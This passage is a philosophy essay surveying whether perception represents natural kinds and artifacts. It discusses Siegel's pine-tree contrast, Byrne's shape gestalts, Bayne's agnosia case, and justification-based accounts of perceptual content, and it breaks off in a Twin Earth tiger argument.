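# Whether perception represents natural kinds and artifacts, and whether content is fixed by what it can justify

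## Perceptual content and the dispute between liberals and conservatives

Philosophers of perception disagree about how much of what people take in at a glance comes from perception and how much from judgement. The dispute extends to causes, emotions and moral qualities, but much of it concerns natural kinds, such as tigers or gold, and artifacts, such as combs or guns. Suppose you glimpse a dark object in a stranger's hand and at once take it for a gun. Liberals hold that perception can represent the object as a gun, just as it represents it as dark. Conservatives hold that perception represents only properties like the object's darkness and outline, and that you judge it to be a gun, too fast to notice yourself judging. Some writers call these the "rich" and "thin" views, as in *Rich or Thin?* (2015), a written exchange in which Susanna Siegel defends the rich view and Alex Byrne the thin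 one.

Both sides agree that you end up believing there is a gun, but they disagree about what went wrong if the object turns out to be a phone. Liberals hold that your perception itself may have been inaccurate. According to conservatives, the only mistake may have been in your belief, and your perception may have been accurate in every respect, since the object really was dark and had that outline.

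### Content as accuracy conditions

The dispute is about the content of perception, in a technical sense of "content." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* contrasts the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, with the contents of a newspaper, which are the information its stories convey. Perceptual content is the second kind, and consists in how a state represents things as being. Philosophers usually specify it by stating the conditions under which the state is accurate. If a grape has to be green for your experience of it to be accurate, then your experience represents greenness. So the question about the stranger is whether the object has to be a gun for your experience to be accurate.

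In Byrne's example, you see a Granny Smith on Siegel's desk and come to believe, more or less immediately, that it is round and green, that it is an apple and edible, and that Siegel likes apples. Byrne and Siegel agree that your experience represents the colour and shape but not Siegel's tastes, because if she turns out to dislike apples, there was nothing wrong with how anything looked. They disagree about whether the experience represents the thing as an apple, or as edible.

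The fact that people's senses mislead them does not by itself show that experiences have accuracy conditions. A car in the driveway can mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, but the car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Most philosophers accept that experiences do have accuracy conditions because we seem able to assess the experience itself. If a red fish looks blue to you, your experience is wrong whatever you believe about the fish. Byrne considers the objection that nobody outside philosophy calls experiences accurate or inaccurate, and replies that people outside philosophy are familiar with visual illusions. That seems enough to assume, for present purposes, that experiences can be accurate or inaccurate.

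A perceptual state is any state of a perceptual system that represents the surroundings, conscious or not. A perceptual experience is a conscious perceptual state, and its phenomenal character is what it is like to have it, which differs, for instance, between seeing red and seeing blue. In *The Significance of High-Level Content*, Silins in effect says that a content belongs to an experience's phenomenal content if and only if every experience with the same phenomenal character has that content. So if someone could have an experience with the same phenomenal character as yours when you glimpsed the object, but which did not represent a gun, then being a gun is not part of your experience's phenomenal content, even if your experience did represent a gun.

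### Low-level and high-level properties

Low-level properties include colour, shape, location and motion for vision, and volume, pitch and timbre for hearing. High-level properties are all the others. Helton's *Recent Issues in High-Level Perception* uses the example of a cat in a hammock. On a conservative view, you see the shapes and colours of both. On a liberal view, you may also see the cat as a cat, the hammock as a hammock, and the bulge in the fabric as caused by the cat's weight.

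Being a cat is a natural-kind property. The members of a natural kind share an underlying nature that does not depend on anyone's interests. Being a hammock is an artifact property. People make hammocks, and what makes something a hammock is usually its function or its maker's intention. Perception might represent one of these kinds of property without representing the other. As Helton notes, critics have objected most strongly to the claim that perception represents natural kinds, because a hidden molecular nature seems unlikely to affect how an object looks, whereas being usable for sitting could more plausibly do so. Functions are also complicated, since "gun" and "weapon" do not cover the same objects.

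Philosophers differ over which properties count as low-level. Siegel lists colour, texture, spatial relations, shape, luminance and motion. Silins lists only colour, shape and location, so seeing a ball move would be high-level perception if his definition were taken literally, though he says he is simplifying. Siegel concedes that her list is somewhat arbitrary, but defends it on the grounds that early vision computes these properties in humans and other animals, and that people perceive any further properties partly by perceiving these. For example, you see a batter send the ball flying partly by seeing the bat's location and shape.

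Bayne, in *Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content* (2009), goes further and doubts that there is any principled line between high-level and low-level properties. Perceptual processing runs through sequences of increasingly abstract stages, and it is far from obvious that one can rank a stage in one sequence against a stage in another. He adds that, strictly, the terms "high-level" and "low-level" apply to representations of properties, and to the properties themselves only by extension. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of any argument that relies on the word "level". It matters less to the dispute about kinds, because nobody counts being a tiger or being a gun as a low-level property.

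Helton takes liberalism to say only that typical adults sometimes perceive some high-level properties, and Cavedon-Taylor (2014), in *Kind Properties and the Metaphysics of Perception*, likewise does not require that people always see things as the kinds of things they are. One good case would therefore establish liberalism, while the conservative has to explain away every candidate. But that case might not settle whether people perceive other high-level properties. For example, proof that people see one event cause another would show that liberalism is true but leave open whether anyone has ever seen a gun as a gun.

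Ordinary talk about how things look does little to settle the dispute. "That looks to be a gun" can mean that the object is probably a gun, given what the speaker sees and knows, or that it resembles guns. Cavedon-Taylor points out that a conservative can accept both readings. Liberals and conservatives disagree about whether the sentence can ever report the experience itself, as "that looks dark" does. Byrne denies that "looks" has several senses, but he too thinks that everyone can agree that a man looks scary and still disagree about what vision represents.

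### Experience, phenomenal character and the visual system

The question "Do we see guns as guns?" combines three questions. The first is what conscious experience represents. The second is what fixes the phenomenal character of experience, including whether representing something as a gun affects what seeing it is like. The third is what the visual system represents at all, consciously or unconsciously. People who answer one of these often write as if they had answered the others, but it is easy to find philosophers who are liberal on one question and conservative on another.

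As Bayne reports his view, Michael Tye holds that the phenomenal character of human vision is limited to the output of sensory modules, which covers features such as being an edge, a corner, square or red. Yet Tye also accepts that people see things as coins and as telescopes. On that view, an experience could represent the object in a stranger's hand as a gun without this adding anything to what the experience was like. Bayne expects many liberals to find the combination puzzling, since they take the content of an experience and its phenomenal content to be the same thing. He also sees a risk that the two sides mean different things by "what it is like". Tye acknowledges a very broad everyday use of the phrase, on which any conscious difference counts as a difference in what it is like, but says that he doesn't use it that way. If liberals do, part of the dispute is verbal. Bayne reasonably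 assumes, but does not show, that a real dispute would remain once the terms were clarified.

Jack Lyons, as Bayne reports his view, holds that learning can enlarge what perception represents without changing the phenomenal character of experience. On this view, when someone learns to tell a melodic minor scale from a diminished one, male chicks from female chicks, or copperhead snakes from their close relatives, their perceptual states acquire new contents, but what it is like to hear the scale or see the animal stays the same.

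The visual system can represent something that visual experience leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015), people with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual parts of the brain, have visual representations of things in a region where they have no conscious visual experience, and when prompted to guess, they identify objects there more often than chance would predict. Siegel distinguishes what the visual system represents from what visual experience presents for this sort of reason. The visual system might detect faces or fear, but that would not settle whether visual experience presents them. She also allows that visual experience might present a property that the visual system alone does not detect.

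Byrne finds "the content of experience" too obscure a notion to base the debate on, and proposes to ask instead about the outputs of a visual module in Jerry Fodor's sense, a system that is fast, mandatory and largely insulated from what the perceiver believes. His question is whether those outputs include the proposition that this is an apple, or only propositions about its being green and round. This is easier to connect with vision science. He and Siegel are therefore not quite answering the same question in their exchange, because hers is about consciousness and his need not be. His question also carries over most easily to a trained system, a neural network that acquired its internal states by learning from data, because we can ask it without taking a view on whether the network is conscious.

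### The main positions

Siegel, Bayne and Robert van Gulick are liberals about experience and its phenomenal character. Van Gulick holds that seeing a telephone as a telephone is part of the visual experience, not just an accompaniment to it. Siegel argues that people can visually experience something as a pine tree, and Bayne draws on a patient with brain damage who could copy drawings well but could not recognise what they showed. Among conservatives, Jesse Prinz holds that only representations from an intermediate stage of processing enter phenomenal consciousness, and that these do not represent ordinary kinds. Byrne excludes kinds from the visual module's output. Fodor takes an intermediate position, on which the module can output "dog" and "apple" but not "French poodle" or "Granny Smith". Helton and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both count Tye among those who deny high-level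 perception, which is right about phenomenal character but misleading about seeing things as coins.

Others question the terms of the debate. Helton notes that Heather Logue has argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether people perceive high-level properties. Lyons and several others divide what looks like a single experience into a sensation and a "seeming". On this view, an expert birdwatcher and a novice looking at the same northern bobwhite share a sensation of colours and shapes, but only the expert has the seeming that a bobwhite is there. Chudnoff and DiDomenico, in *The Epistemic Unity of Perception*, find no compelling reason to accept this division. Sacchi (2025), in *Against the Conceptualist Argument against Sensory Liberalism*, divides liberals into sensory liberals, who think that the phenomenal character of high-level perception can be purely sensory, and cognitive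 liberals, who think that it cannot.

Some philosophers deny that experiences have content at all. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that the sensory part of an experience is a raw feel that represents nothing, and that only judgements are true or false. Charles Travis reaches a similar conclusion from naive realism, the view that seeing something consists in standing in a relation of awareness to the thing itself. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner, you may take them to be having an affair. For Travis, the experience just places Sid and Pia in view, and only your taking them to be having an affair can be accurate or inaccurate. In *Siegel's Contents*, he credits Siegel with being one of the few who argue that experience has content before asking how rich that content is. Schellenberg (2017), in *In Defense of Perceptual Content*, defends the opposing view that perceiving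 is by its nature a matter of representing the environment. Wilson (2022) takes a middle position in *Does Property-Perception Entail the Content View?*, holding that naive realists should grant that experiences have accuracy conditions but denying that experiences therefore have content of any philosophically significant kind.

Siegel and others argue that philosophers who deny that experiences have content can still take a side on whether we perceive kinds such as guns and tigers. They can ask which properties people are visually aware of, instead of which ones their experiences represent. Cavedon-Taylor objects that naive realists can allow for awareness of kinds only by making substantial assumptions about what kind properties are, which representationalists don't need to make. Most of the literature on kinds uses the language of content, but naive realists can read it as being about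 awareness if they keep those assumptions in mind.

### What a state represents and what it can justify

Introspection has not settled the dispute. Bayne describes the liberal asking whether there isn't something it is like to see a tomato as a tomato, and the conservative shaking his head in puzzlement. Another approach is to look at which beliefs an experience can justify.

Justification is immediate when it does not depend on having justification for any other belief. A pain can give you immediate justification for believing that you are in pain, whereas a thermometer can justify you in believing that you have a fever only if you also have reason to think that the thermometer works. A belief can be formed quickly without being immediately justified. Silins imagines giving a friend the complete films of Lars von Trier and later spotting the set in the friend's living room, still in its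 shrink wrap. He believes at once, without conscious reasoning, that the friend hasn't watched them, but his justification depends on his justification for thinking that nobody watches a boxed set without opening it. So how quickly you took the dark object for a gun is poor evidence that any justification you had was immediate.

Justification is defeasible when further evidence can remove it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Until you learn about the illusion, your experience justifies you in believing that they differ. Afterwards it no longer does, although they look just as unequal as before. In the same way, learning that you have wandered onto a film set would take away whatever justification you had for believing that the stranger was armed. (Epistemologists called "phenomenal conservatives" hold that whenever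 something perceptually seems to be so, you have some defeasible justification to believe it. Despite the name, that is a thesis about justification, and a liberal about content can accept it.)

Silins sets out two principles that would connect content with justification. One, Experience to Belief, holds that if an experience has the high-level content that *p*, it gives you immediate, at least defeasible, justification to believe that *p*. This principle is a large part of why the dispute matters to epistemologists. If all justified beliefs about our surroundings must rest on beliefs that experience justifies immediately, it is much easier to explain how they are justified when that foundation includes beliefs about tigers and guns than when it is limited to beliefs about colours and shapes.

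Belief to Experience is the converse claim that if an experience gives you immediate justification to believe a high-level proposition, then the experience has that proposition as its content. The restriction to immediate justification matters because someone who knows how vision works can use an experience of red to justify the belief that the cones in their eyes are responding to light, but nobody supposes that the experience represents cones.

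Anyone who accepts Belief to Experience, or a looser version of it, can treat what an experience can justify as evidence of what it represents (the justification test). In the stranger example, if your glimpse could justify you in believing that the object is a gun, without help from a further belief about what guns look like, that is evidence that the glimpse represented a gun. Werner, in *An Epistemic Argument for Liberalism about Perceptual Content* (2019), argues for liberalism from a principle of this kind, qualified by "other things being equal". Silins rejects Belief to Experience.

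A much stronger claim, the justification-based account, is that a state has its content because of what it can justify. Someone who uses the justification test can treat what a state justifies merely as evidence of its content, as the depth of a footprint is evidence of the walker's weight. Fred Dretske, for example, held that an experience gets its content from the sensory system's biological function of providing information. Other philosophers hold that phenomenal character fixes at least some content. Followers of either view can use the test as long as justification and content go together reliably. On the justification-based account, the power to justify determines content, with no independent source such as biological function or phenomenal character.

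The two claims are therefore open to different objections. An experience that immediately justifies a belief about something it does not represent would be a problem for both, though the test could survive a few exceptions because it is meant only to supply evidence. If experiences can justify beliefs only because they already have the contents they have, the justification-based account would have the order of explanation backwards, but the test could still work.

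## Arguments from contrasting experiences

Introspecting on a single experience has not settled the dispute, so liberals often compare two. They look for a pair in which someone looks at the same object under the same conditions, but what the experience is like differs, and they ask what best explains the difference. Siegel calls this the method of phenomenal contrast and defends it at length in *The Contents of Visual Experience*. Her best-known example, from *Which Properties are Represented in Perception?* (2006), concerns pine trees.

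### Learning to recognise pine trees

Suppose that you have never seen a pine tree, and someone hires you to cut down all the pines in a grove of many kinds of tree. Your employer points out which ones are pines. After some weeks you can pick them out at a glance. Siegel thinks that looking at a pine will by then be different for you from what it was on the first day. Logue, in *Visual Experience of Natural Kind Properties*, reconstructs Siegel's argument from this case, and its premises come to the following:

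1. Your overall experience of looking at a pine has a different phenomenal character after you learn to recognise pines than it had before.
2. If your overall experience differs in this way, so does your visual experience.
3. If your visual experience differs in phenomenal character, it differs in content.
4. If it differs in content, the difference is that your later visual experience represents the tree as a pine and your earlier one did not.

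Your overall experience includes everything you are conscious of at a given time, such as sounds, emotions and passing thoughts as well as what you see. If all four premises are true, people can visually experience things as pines, and liberalism is true. One could make the same argument about a police recruit who learns to recognise guns. Siegel accepts that conservatives can explain many other contrasts, because liberalism needs only one good case.

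Few philosophers dispute that the overall experience changes. Logue compares how her street struck her just after she moved in with how it strikes her now, and Bayne compares hearing "il fait froid" before and after learning French. Byrne says the change is not obvious in every case, but grants it for the sake of argument. Jesse Prinz grants it too, but doubts that it shows as much as Siegel needs. Learning may change how people ordinarily experience a thing without giving them a kind of experience they could not have had before. Someone who knows no Russian might look at the Russian for "a cat on a mat" and happen to picture a cat on a mat. Prinz asks whether it is so obvious that her experience would differ from that of someone who could read it.

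### Whether the change is in visual experience

The obvious alternative is that the expert has a conscious thought that the novice lacks. When you look at the tree after weeks of practice, you judge that it is a pine, and perhaps that judgement explains why the experience feels different.

Siegel replies with another case. Suppose that, once you are an expert, someone tells you that the forest in front of you is a hologram. You will no longer judge that you are looking at a pine, but your experience will still be like that of looking at one, so the judgement cannot explain how your experience changed when you became an expert. A conservative might then say that you merely entertain the thought of a pine without endorsing it. Siegel answers that entertaining a thought is an explicit event in consciousness, and that the change in how pines strike you does not seem to need such an event.

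In *On Experiencing High-Level Properties*, Reiland accepts both points but thinks that Siegel has overlooked the seemings that Lyons and others distinguish from sensations. The hologram can still seem to be a pine to someone who knows that it is not one, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still seem unequal to someone who knows that they are equal. On his view, seemings are a distinct kind of mental event. Like perceptual experiences, they just happen to you, but like judgements, they require you to have the relevant concepts. He thinks that they have a phenomenal character of their own, partly like that of sensation and partly like that of thought. If he is right, your visual experience could be the same on your first day and in your last week, and the overall difference could come from the seeming that you have acquired. Siegel's point about explicit events does not rule this out, because she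 has not described a case in which the change occurs but the tree does not seem to be a pine.

Brogaard (2012), in *Do we perceive natural kind properties?*, considers four replies to Siegel and finds this one the most plausible. To show that experiences and seemings are different states, she points out that your experience may represent seventeen people in a seminar room even though it does not visually seem to you that there are exactly seventeen. In this example the experience has a content that the seeming lacks, but her reply to Siegel requires the reverse, a seeming with a content that the experience lacks.

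It is also unclear whether a conservative who accepts seemings is still a conservative. Reiland admits that his view is a middle position, and suspects that Tye would classify it as liberal and Siegel as conservative. He takes the remaining disagreement to be about whether the states that give us information about kinds have the same sensory character as those that give us information about colours, which is more than a verbal disagreement. In *Rich or Thin?*, Siegel considers a similar proposal about causation, that people have experiences of causes which have all the hallmarks of perceptual experience but are not perceptual. She calls this "a distinction without a difference". Her complaint would also apply to Reiland's seemings if only the label set them apart from visual experiences. He says that their dependence on concepts sets them apart, so his reply depends on his claim that you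 need the concept of a pine to have the experience you have at the end.

Helton (2015), in *Two Worlds, One Mind*, suggests that conservatives should appeal to a different kind of thought. Psychologists distinguish slow, deliberate reasoning from "System 1" processes, which produce thoughts quickly and automatically. When you look at a mandolin, she suggests, you may see only its shape and colour, which may immediately trigger the thought that it is a mandolin. Helton argues that you cannot tell by introspection whether you are having a single perceptual experience of a mandolin or a perceptual experience of a shape together with a very fast thought. If so, you might be able to establish by introspection that something changes when you learn to recognise pines, but not whether the change is in perception or in thought.

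Prinz thinks part of the change occurs outside vision. Someone who has learned to recognise pines may faintly imagine their smell or the feel of their needles, or hear the word "pine" in their head. He also worries that Siegel's reasoning would lead to implausible conclusions. Suppose a lecturer asks students to raise their hands if they are hungry, then if they are married, then if they are followers of Kant. The raised hands mean something new each time, and the lecturer's overall experience may change with their meaning, but it would go too far to conclude that people can visually experience someone as a Kantian. Siegel could answer that her examples involve skills that take a long time to acquire, whereas anyone can learn in a moment what a show of hands means. This distinguishes the cases, but it does not explain why long practice should add kinds to visual experience, when it might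 only make someone better at seeing shapes.

### Attention and familiarity

Even if your visual experience changes, its content might not. Logue thinks this is the weakest point in Siegel's argument, and draws on an objection by Richard Price. Someone who can recognise pines pays more attention to the features that distinguish them from other trees. So you might experience exactly the same colours and shapes as on the first day, but attend to them differently. Siegel could insist that the phenomenal character of an experience changes only if the properties experienced change too. But Logue notes that Siegel herself calls this principle controversial and does not rest her argument on it.

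Brogaard makes a similar suggestion about familiarity. When you take off your glasses, your experience becomes blurry, but it does not represent the world as blurry. Perhaps when the pine comes to look familiar, what the experience is like similarly changes without any change in what it represents. According to Logue, Siegel replies that there is no reason to believe in a feeling of familiarity that represents nothing. Brogaard's comparison with blur gives some reason, though not everyone will accept her description of blurry experiences.

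Brogaard also offers an explanation in which the content does change. Your later experience might represent the tree as familiar, meaning that you have experienced other things with the same superficial properties. This would explain the contrast without any content about pines. But being familiar is neither a colour nor a shape, so a conservative who accepted this explanation would have to concede that people can experience at least one high-level property, and could defend only the narrower claim that people do not experience kinds.

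Familiarity cannot explain every contrast liberals use. Bayne mentions the drawing that you can see as either a young woman or an old one. Someone who knows the drawing well is familiar with both ways of seeing it, but their experience still changes when they switch from one to the other. Attention is harder to exclude as an explanation. In another of Bayne's examples, you are looking at something distant in poor light and suddenly recognise it as a dog. He sees no reason why your experience of its colour and shape must have changed at that moment. He may be right, but your attention might well have moved to its head or legs as you recognised it, and his description doesn't rule this out.

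### A new shape or a new kind

The remaining premise is that if the content changes, the new content is about the kind. Byrne denies this. He thinks that as people learn to recognise a kind of thing, their experience comes to represent a more complicated shape.

Byrne makes the case with teacups, which vary less in appearance than pines do. Suppose you learn to recognise teacups, and they then look different to you. Byrne explains this by saying that your experience now represents a distinctive overall shape, which he calls a "teacup gestalt". A rock could have that shape by chance, but it wouldn't be a teacup, since teacups exist only where people drink tea. A broken teacup could lack the shape. In practice, though, hardly anything except a teacup has it, and every teacup you could recognise by sight does. *Can We See Natural Kind Properties?* (2015) likewise argues that such shapes explain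 Siegel's contrasts just as well as kinds do.

One of the two objections Byrne attributes to Siegel is that any shape abstract enough to be common to all teacups would be common to other things too, such as coffee mugs. Byrne replies that teacups have smaller bases than mugs and are lower and wider than coffee cups. His reply extends to other kinds. Guns, hair dryers and electric drills have roughly the same outline, but if you can tell a gun from a drill by sight, you must be using some visible difference, and a conservative can say that your experience represents it. Bayne's discussion of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex suggests an answer for liberals. These experts rely on visible cues but usually cannot say which. Perhaps their visual systems register the cues unconsciously, and all they experience is that one chick seems male and another female. Bayne presents this only as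 an open possibility.

Siegel's other objection is that a change in interpretation can make something look different even though its shape looks the same. After getting to know someone, you might come to see a certain contortion of their face as an expression of doubt. Byrne responds that Siegel has not shown that the face would look any different.

Byrne then argues for his explanation using greebles, figures that psychologists invented to study how people recognise objects. Anything with parts of certain shapes in a certain arrangement is a greeble. So if greebles look different to people who have learned to recognise them, the new content can only be about shape. He imagines a fungus, the "grooble", whose typical members have exactly the shape of a greeble. Someone who learns to recognise groobles sees the same shapes and goes through the same training. Byrne concludes that the simplest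 explanation of why groobles come to look different is that here, too, the new content is about shape.

A liberal could change the order of events and suppose that you first learn to recognise greebles and only later discover that they are fungi. If they then look different to you, their shape cannot explain why. Byrne replies that this would require a new belief to change what you see. He does not think that beliefs influence vision in this way, so he expects the fungi to look the same, though he admits that many psychologists disagree about the influence of belief. Siegel says that her method does not depend on which processes produce an experience, and that experience could come to represent kinds through long practice, without help from belief. That is a fair reply to the charge that liberals need beliefs to influence vision. However, long practice also makes people better at seeing shapes,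 so Byrne's explanation remains available for exactly the cases in which Siegel's is most credible. To exclude it, liberals would need two experiences that differ in phenomenal character but not in anything to do with shape, colour or attention, and I know of no example in this literature that both sides accept.

Some philosophers who accept that we perceive many high-level properties still reject Siegel's example. Voltolini (2026), in *The necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for a higher level property*, reports that Tyler Burge allows perception to represent something as food, or one thing as colliding with another, but denies that it represents anything as a pine tree, because being a pine depends on a hidden nature. Prinz holds that an experience can come to represent tigers because people use it to detect them, but that this adds nothing to what the experience is like beyond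 the stripes and the outline. On his view, the phenomenal contrast would then be no evidence of this content, even though the experience has it.

### Associative agnosia

Bayne's contrast starts from the loss of an ability instead of its acquisition. People with visual agnosia have trouble recognising what they see, though their eyes work and their basic vision is largely intact. Patients with the apperceptive form cannot perceive shapes properly or copy pictures. Those with the associative form seem to perceive shapes well but do not recognise familiar kinds of object.

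Bayne draws on a patient whom Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described in 1971. For his first three weeks in hospital, the patient could not identify common objects by sight, and did not know what was on his plate until he tasted it. He described a stethoscope as "a long cord with a round thing at the end" and asked whether it was a watch. He thought a can opener might be a key, and he could name a cigarette lighter only once the examiner had lit it. He identified objects immediately when he touched them. He could make excellent copies of drawings but not name what they showed, and he could match drawings of objects he did not recognise. He sometimes made mistakes in telling patterns apart because he took flaws in the paper or ink to be part of them.

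Bayne thinks it extremely plausible that what it was like for the patient to see things had changed. The patient's copying and matching suggest that his experience still represented shapes as before. Bayne infers that the patient's experience no longer represented objects as stethoscopes, can openers and combs, and so that the experience of people without agnosia does represent them that way. If the argument works, it supports liberalism about artifacts more directly than about natural kinds, since most of the objects the patient failed to recognise were artifacts.

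Reiland objects that Bayne moves too quickly from the patient's overall experience to conclusions about his visual experience. The strangeness of looking at a stethoscope and not knowing what it was could have come from the absence of a judgement, or of a seeming, while the stethoscope looked just as it does to anyone else.

Tye's account of recognition would support this objection. He holds that recognising an object by sight has two components, the object's looking a certain way and your forming a belief about it on that basis. Bayne replies that if this were right, supplying the belief should restore recognition. When the examiners told the patient what an object was, he often said, "Yes, I see it now," and could then point out its parts, such as the stem and bowl of a pipe. But when they asked what he would say if they told him it was not really a pipe, he said he would take their word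 for it. He never wavered like this about objects he had touched or heard. Bayne adds that the improvement seems to have been temporary, and that other reports of associative agnosia describe no such improvement.

This seems to me weaker evidence than Bayne takes it to be. The patient believed the object was a pipe because the examiners had said so, and it was reasonable for him to become less sure when they raised a doubt. His wavering does suggest that his visual experience gave the belief little support on its own. Conservatives can accept that, because they think nobody's visual experience supports such a belief without something else, such as knowing what pipes look like. The patient might have lost the ability to apply that knowledge to what he saw. Bayne also assumes that patients like this keep their concepts, since they can reason about pipes and recognise them by touch, though he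 acknowledges some evidence that their knowledge of the objects is not fully intact.

Brogaard proposes that the visual system represents kinds unconsciously. If your visual system identified something as a pipe and passed this on to your beliefs without the identification entering your experience, you would find it hard not to believe that the thing was a pipe. A patient whose visual system no longer did this would find it easier to give up the belief. This would explain the patient's behaviour and Bayne's observation that a pipe still looks like a pipe to you whatever you believe about it. A conservative, who denies that experience represents kinds, can accept this explanation but must then grant that the visual system represents them.

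Helton disputes Bayne's account of the condition. She argues that patients with associative agnosia have lost the ability to put the parts of an object together into a whole. In her view, they can copy a drawing because they can see each part, but they cannot take in how the parts relate all at once. Martha Farah reviewed 99 cases in 1990 and found that the few patients whom researchers had properly tested for this problem all had it. In 2004, Jean-François Delvenne and colleagues tested a patient who had good visual acuity and could copy figures. They showed him drawings of unfamiliar objects and asked which could exist in three dimensions and which, like M. C. Escher's staircases, could not. They also asked him whether pairs of unfamiliar objects were the same or differed slightly in the arrangement of their parts, such as whether the "arms" pointed up or down. He did worse than healthy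 people on both tasks. The objects did not belong to any familiar kind, so an inability to see what kind of thing they were cannot explain his poor performance.

If Helton is right, patients' experience differs from other people's in how it represents shape. Conservatives expect this sort of difference, and patients might have lost Byrne's gestalts. Elsewhere in the dissertation, though, Helton argues that people see the intentions of others, so she is not herself defending conservatism.

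Helton concedes that her evidence consists only of Farah's review and Delvenne's single patient. Rubens and Benson's patient does not fit her account easily, because he had no difficulty telling apart complex patterns that differed only subtly, which sounds close to the task that Delvenne's patient did badly on. He may have compared the patterns piece by piece, as his mistakes over flaws in the paper suggest, but the report does not settle this. Helton's evidence also does not show that trouble with wholes is these patients' only impairment. It does show that copying a drawing accurately is not enough to establish that someone sees shapes normally, and Bayne's argument depends heavily on assuming that it is. A patient who passed tests like Delvenne's and still could not recognise a comb would be much stronger evidence for liberalism.

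### Whether there is a fact of the matter

Logue finds the arguments on both sides inconclusive, and suggests that this might be because there is no fact about whether people visually experience natural kinds. She says the absence of such a fact would be a good explanation if the dispute reached a dead end, but she does not claim that it has. She calls this explanation a last resort for people who have studied the arguments thoroughly and remain unconvinced by them.

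Logue describes two ways in which there could be no fact. Suppose you are looking at a banana and using your ability to recognise bananas. You might definitely be in a state that is about a banana, while the meaning of the word "experience" doesn't settle whether that state counts as an experience. The indeterminacy is then in our language. Alternatively, the indeterminacy might be in the mind itself, so that you are in a visual state and there is no fact about whether it is about a banana. Logue compares this to a man whose head doesn't settle whether he is bald. She notes that philosophers disagree about whether this second kind of indeterminacy is possible.

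On her proposal, you could definitely be justified in believing there is a banana in front of you, but it might be indeterminate whether your experience justifies that belief immediately, meaning on its own, or only together with beliefs about what bananas look like. If so, we could not use the justification test to find out what the experience represents, because the test depends on what the experience immediately justifies.

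Logue considers the alternative that there is a fact of the matter but we cannot discover it, and sees no reason to believe this apart from the deadlock itself and objections to indeterminacy. Helton's work gives a reason to believe the weaker claim that introspection cannot discover it. If introspection cannot distinguish a perceptual experience from a fast thought, arguments that rely on introspection would end in deadlock even if other methods could discover the fact. Logue agrees that philosophers should see what vision science can show before they conclude that there is no fact, so that conclusion seems premature.

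### Sensory and cognitive liberalism

Liberals also disagree among themselves about what high-level perception is like. Michelle Montague, whose argument Sacchi sets out and opposes, holds that perceiving something as a pine requires using the concept of a pine, and that using a concept always adds a cognitive phenomenal character, of the sort that belongs to thought. Perceiving a pine as a pine would therefore never be purely sensory. Montague agrees with Siegel that people perceive kinds, but also with conservatives that the sensory part of experience extends only to low-level properties.

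Montague argues that to see a tree as a pine you must recognise it, which roughly means identifying it as a thing you have met before. Montague concludes that recognition requires concepts, because you need them to judge that something is "the same again". Sacchi accepts that such judgements need concepts but denies that perceptual recognition has to involve a judgement. She draws on Ned Block's distinction between concepts and perceptual categories. Perception can sort colours into reds and greens without the perceiver applying a concept of red, and Block thinks it can also sort some high-level properties this way. Learning to recognise pines might therefore give you a new perceptual category rather than a new concept. This would also help sensory liberals answer Reiland, who likewise assumes that nothing can seem to be a pine to someone who lacks the concept.

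Montague also objects that a thing can look green because of how light affects your senses, but your senses alone cannot make something look like a tree. She thinks the two kinds of looking must therefore differ in phenomenal character, and anyone who holds that both are purely sensory has to explain the difference. Sacchi replies that they differ in structure, adapting a proposal by Daniel Burnston. Psychologists describe colours as points in a space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Burnston adds higher-order dimensions, which capture how lower-level features vary together. On this account, representing something as a pine means representing a characteristic pattern of variation in features such as leaf colour and trunk shape. Sacchi thinks this extra structure affects what the experience is like, though the experience remains entirely sensory.

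She thinks sensory liberalism also better explains why recognition is fast, automatic and hard to resist, and how people could acquire concepts from perception. If you needed the concept of a pine to see pines as pines, you could hardly get the concept by seeing them that way.

Sacchi sets out only to show that liberals need not accept Montague's claim about concepts, and she succeeds. She assumes that people perceive some high-level properties but does not say which. The examples of high-level categories she takes from Block are number and causation, and according to Byrne, Block thinks it improbable that perception represents anything as a teacup. Her use of Burnston's proposal also brings her close to the conservatives. Byrne could agree that experts come to represent a characteristic pattern of shapes and colours, and would deny only that representing the pattern amounts to representing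 the tree as a pine. Burnston holds that the kind is something "over and above" the features it depends on, but a conservative will ask what it adds to them, since a tree that was not a pine could have the same pattern.

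## Lookalikes, hidden natures and functions

A plastic lemon can look exactly like a real one. Suppose you see a plastic lemon in a fruit bowl and believe it is a lemon. Your belief is false, but it is less clear whether your experience is also inaccurate.

The two sides disagree about the plastic lemon as they do about the phone mistaken for a gun. A liberal who thinks that people see lemons as lemons should say that your experience was inaccurate, while a conservative should say that it represented the object only as yellow, oval and dimpled, which it is. According to *Contribution to a book symposium on William Lycan's Perceptual Content in Philosophia*, Lycan thinks that a single perceptual state can represent an array of colours and shapes and thereby also represent a pine tree. His view suggests that your experience of the plastic lemon could be accurate in one layer of its content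 and inaccurate in another. This is still closer to the liberal answer, since it puts some of the error in the experience.

Liberals and conservatives agree that a plastic lemon resembles a lemon, so saying that it looks like one doesn't settle their dispute. Nor does the fact that it still looks like a lemon after you learn that it is plastic. Liberals can compare it to the Müller-Lyer lines, which still look unequal after you have measured them, but those lines appear to have lengths that they don't have. A good enough plastic lemon has every colour and shape it appears to have, and you would need to cut it open to discover that it isn't a real lemon.

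### The tiger and its duplicate

Lookalikes are a general problem for liberals about natural kinds, because many philosophers think that membership in a natural kind depends on hidden features. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that what makes something water is its molecular structure, which you can't see by looking at a glass of water. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid people drink there has a different chemical composition.

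We can tell the same story about tigers. Suppose that Twin Earth has no tigers, but has striped animals of an unrelated species that look exactly like them. Ann, on Earth, has learned to recognise tigers. Her counterpart, Twin Ann, has learned to recognise the lookalikes. The argument against liberalism then goes as follows:

1. When Ann looks at a tiger and Twin Ann looks at a lookalike, their experiences have the same phenomenal character.
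2. Twin Ann is not misperceiving the animal.
3. If her experience represented it as a tiger, she would be misperceiving it.
4. So her experience does not represent it as a tiger.
5. A content belongs to an experience's phenomenal content only if every experience with the same phenomenal character has that content.
6. So being a tiger is not part of the phenomenal content of Ann's experience.

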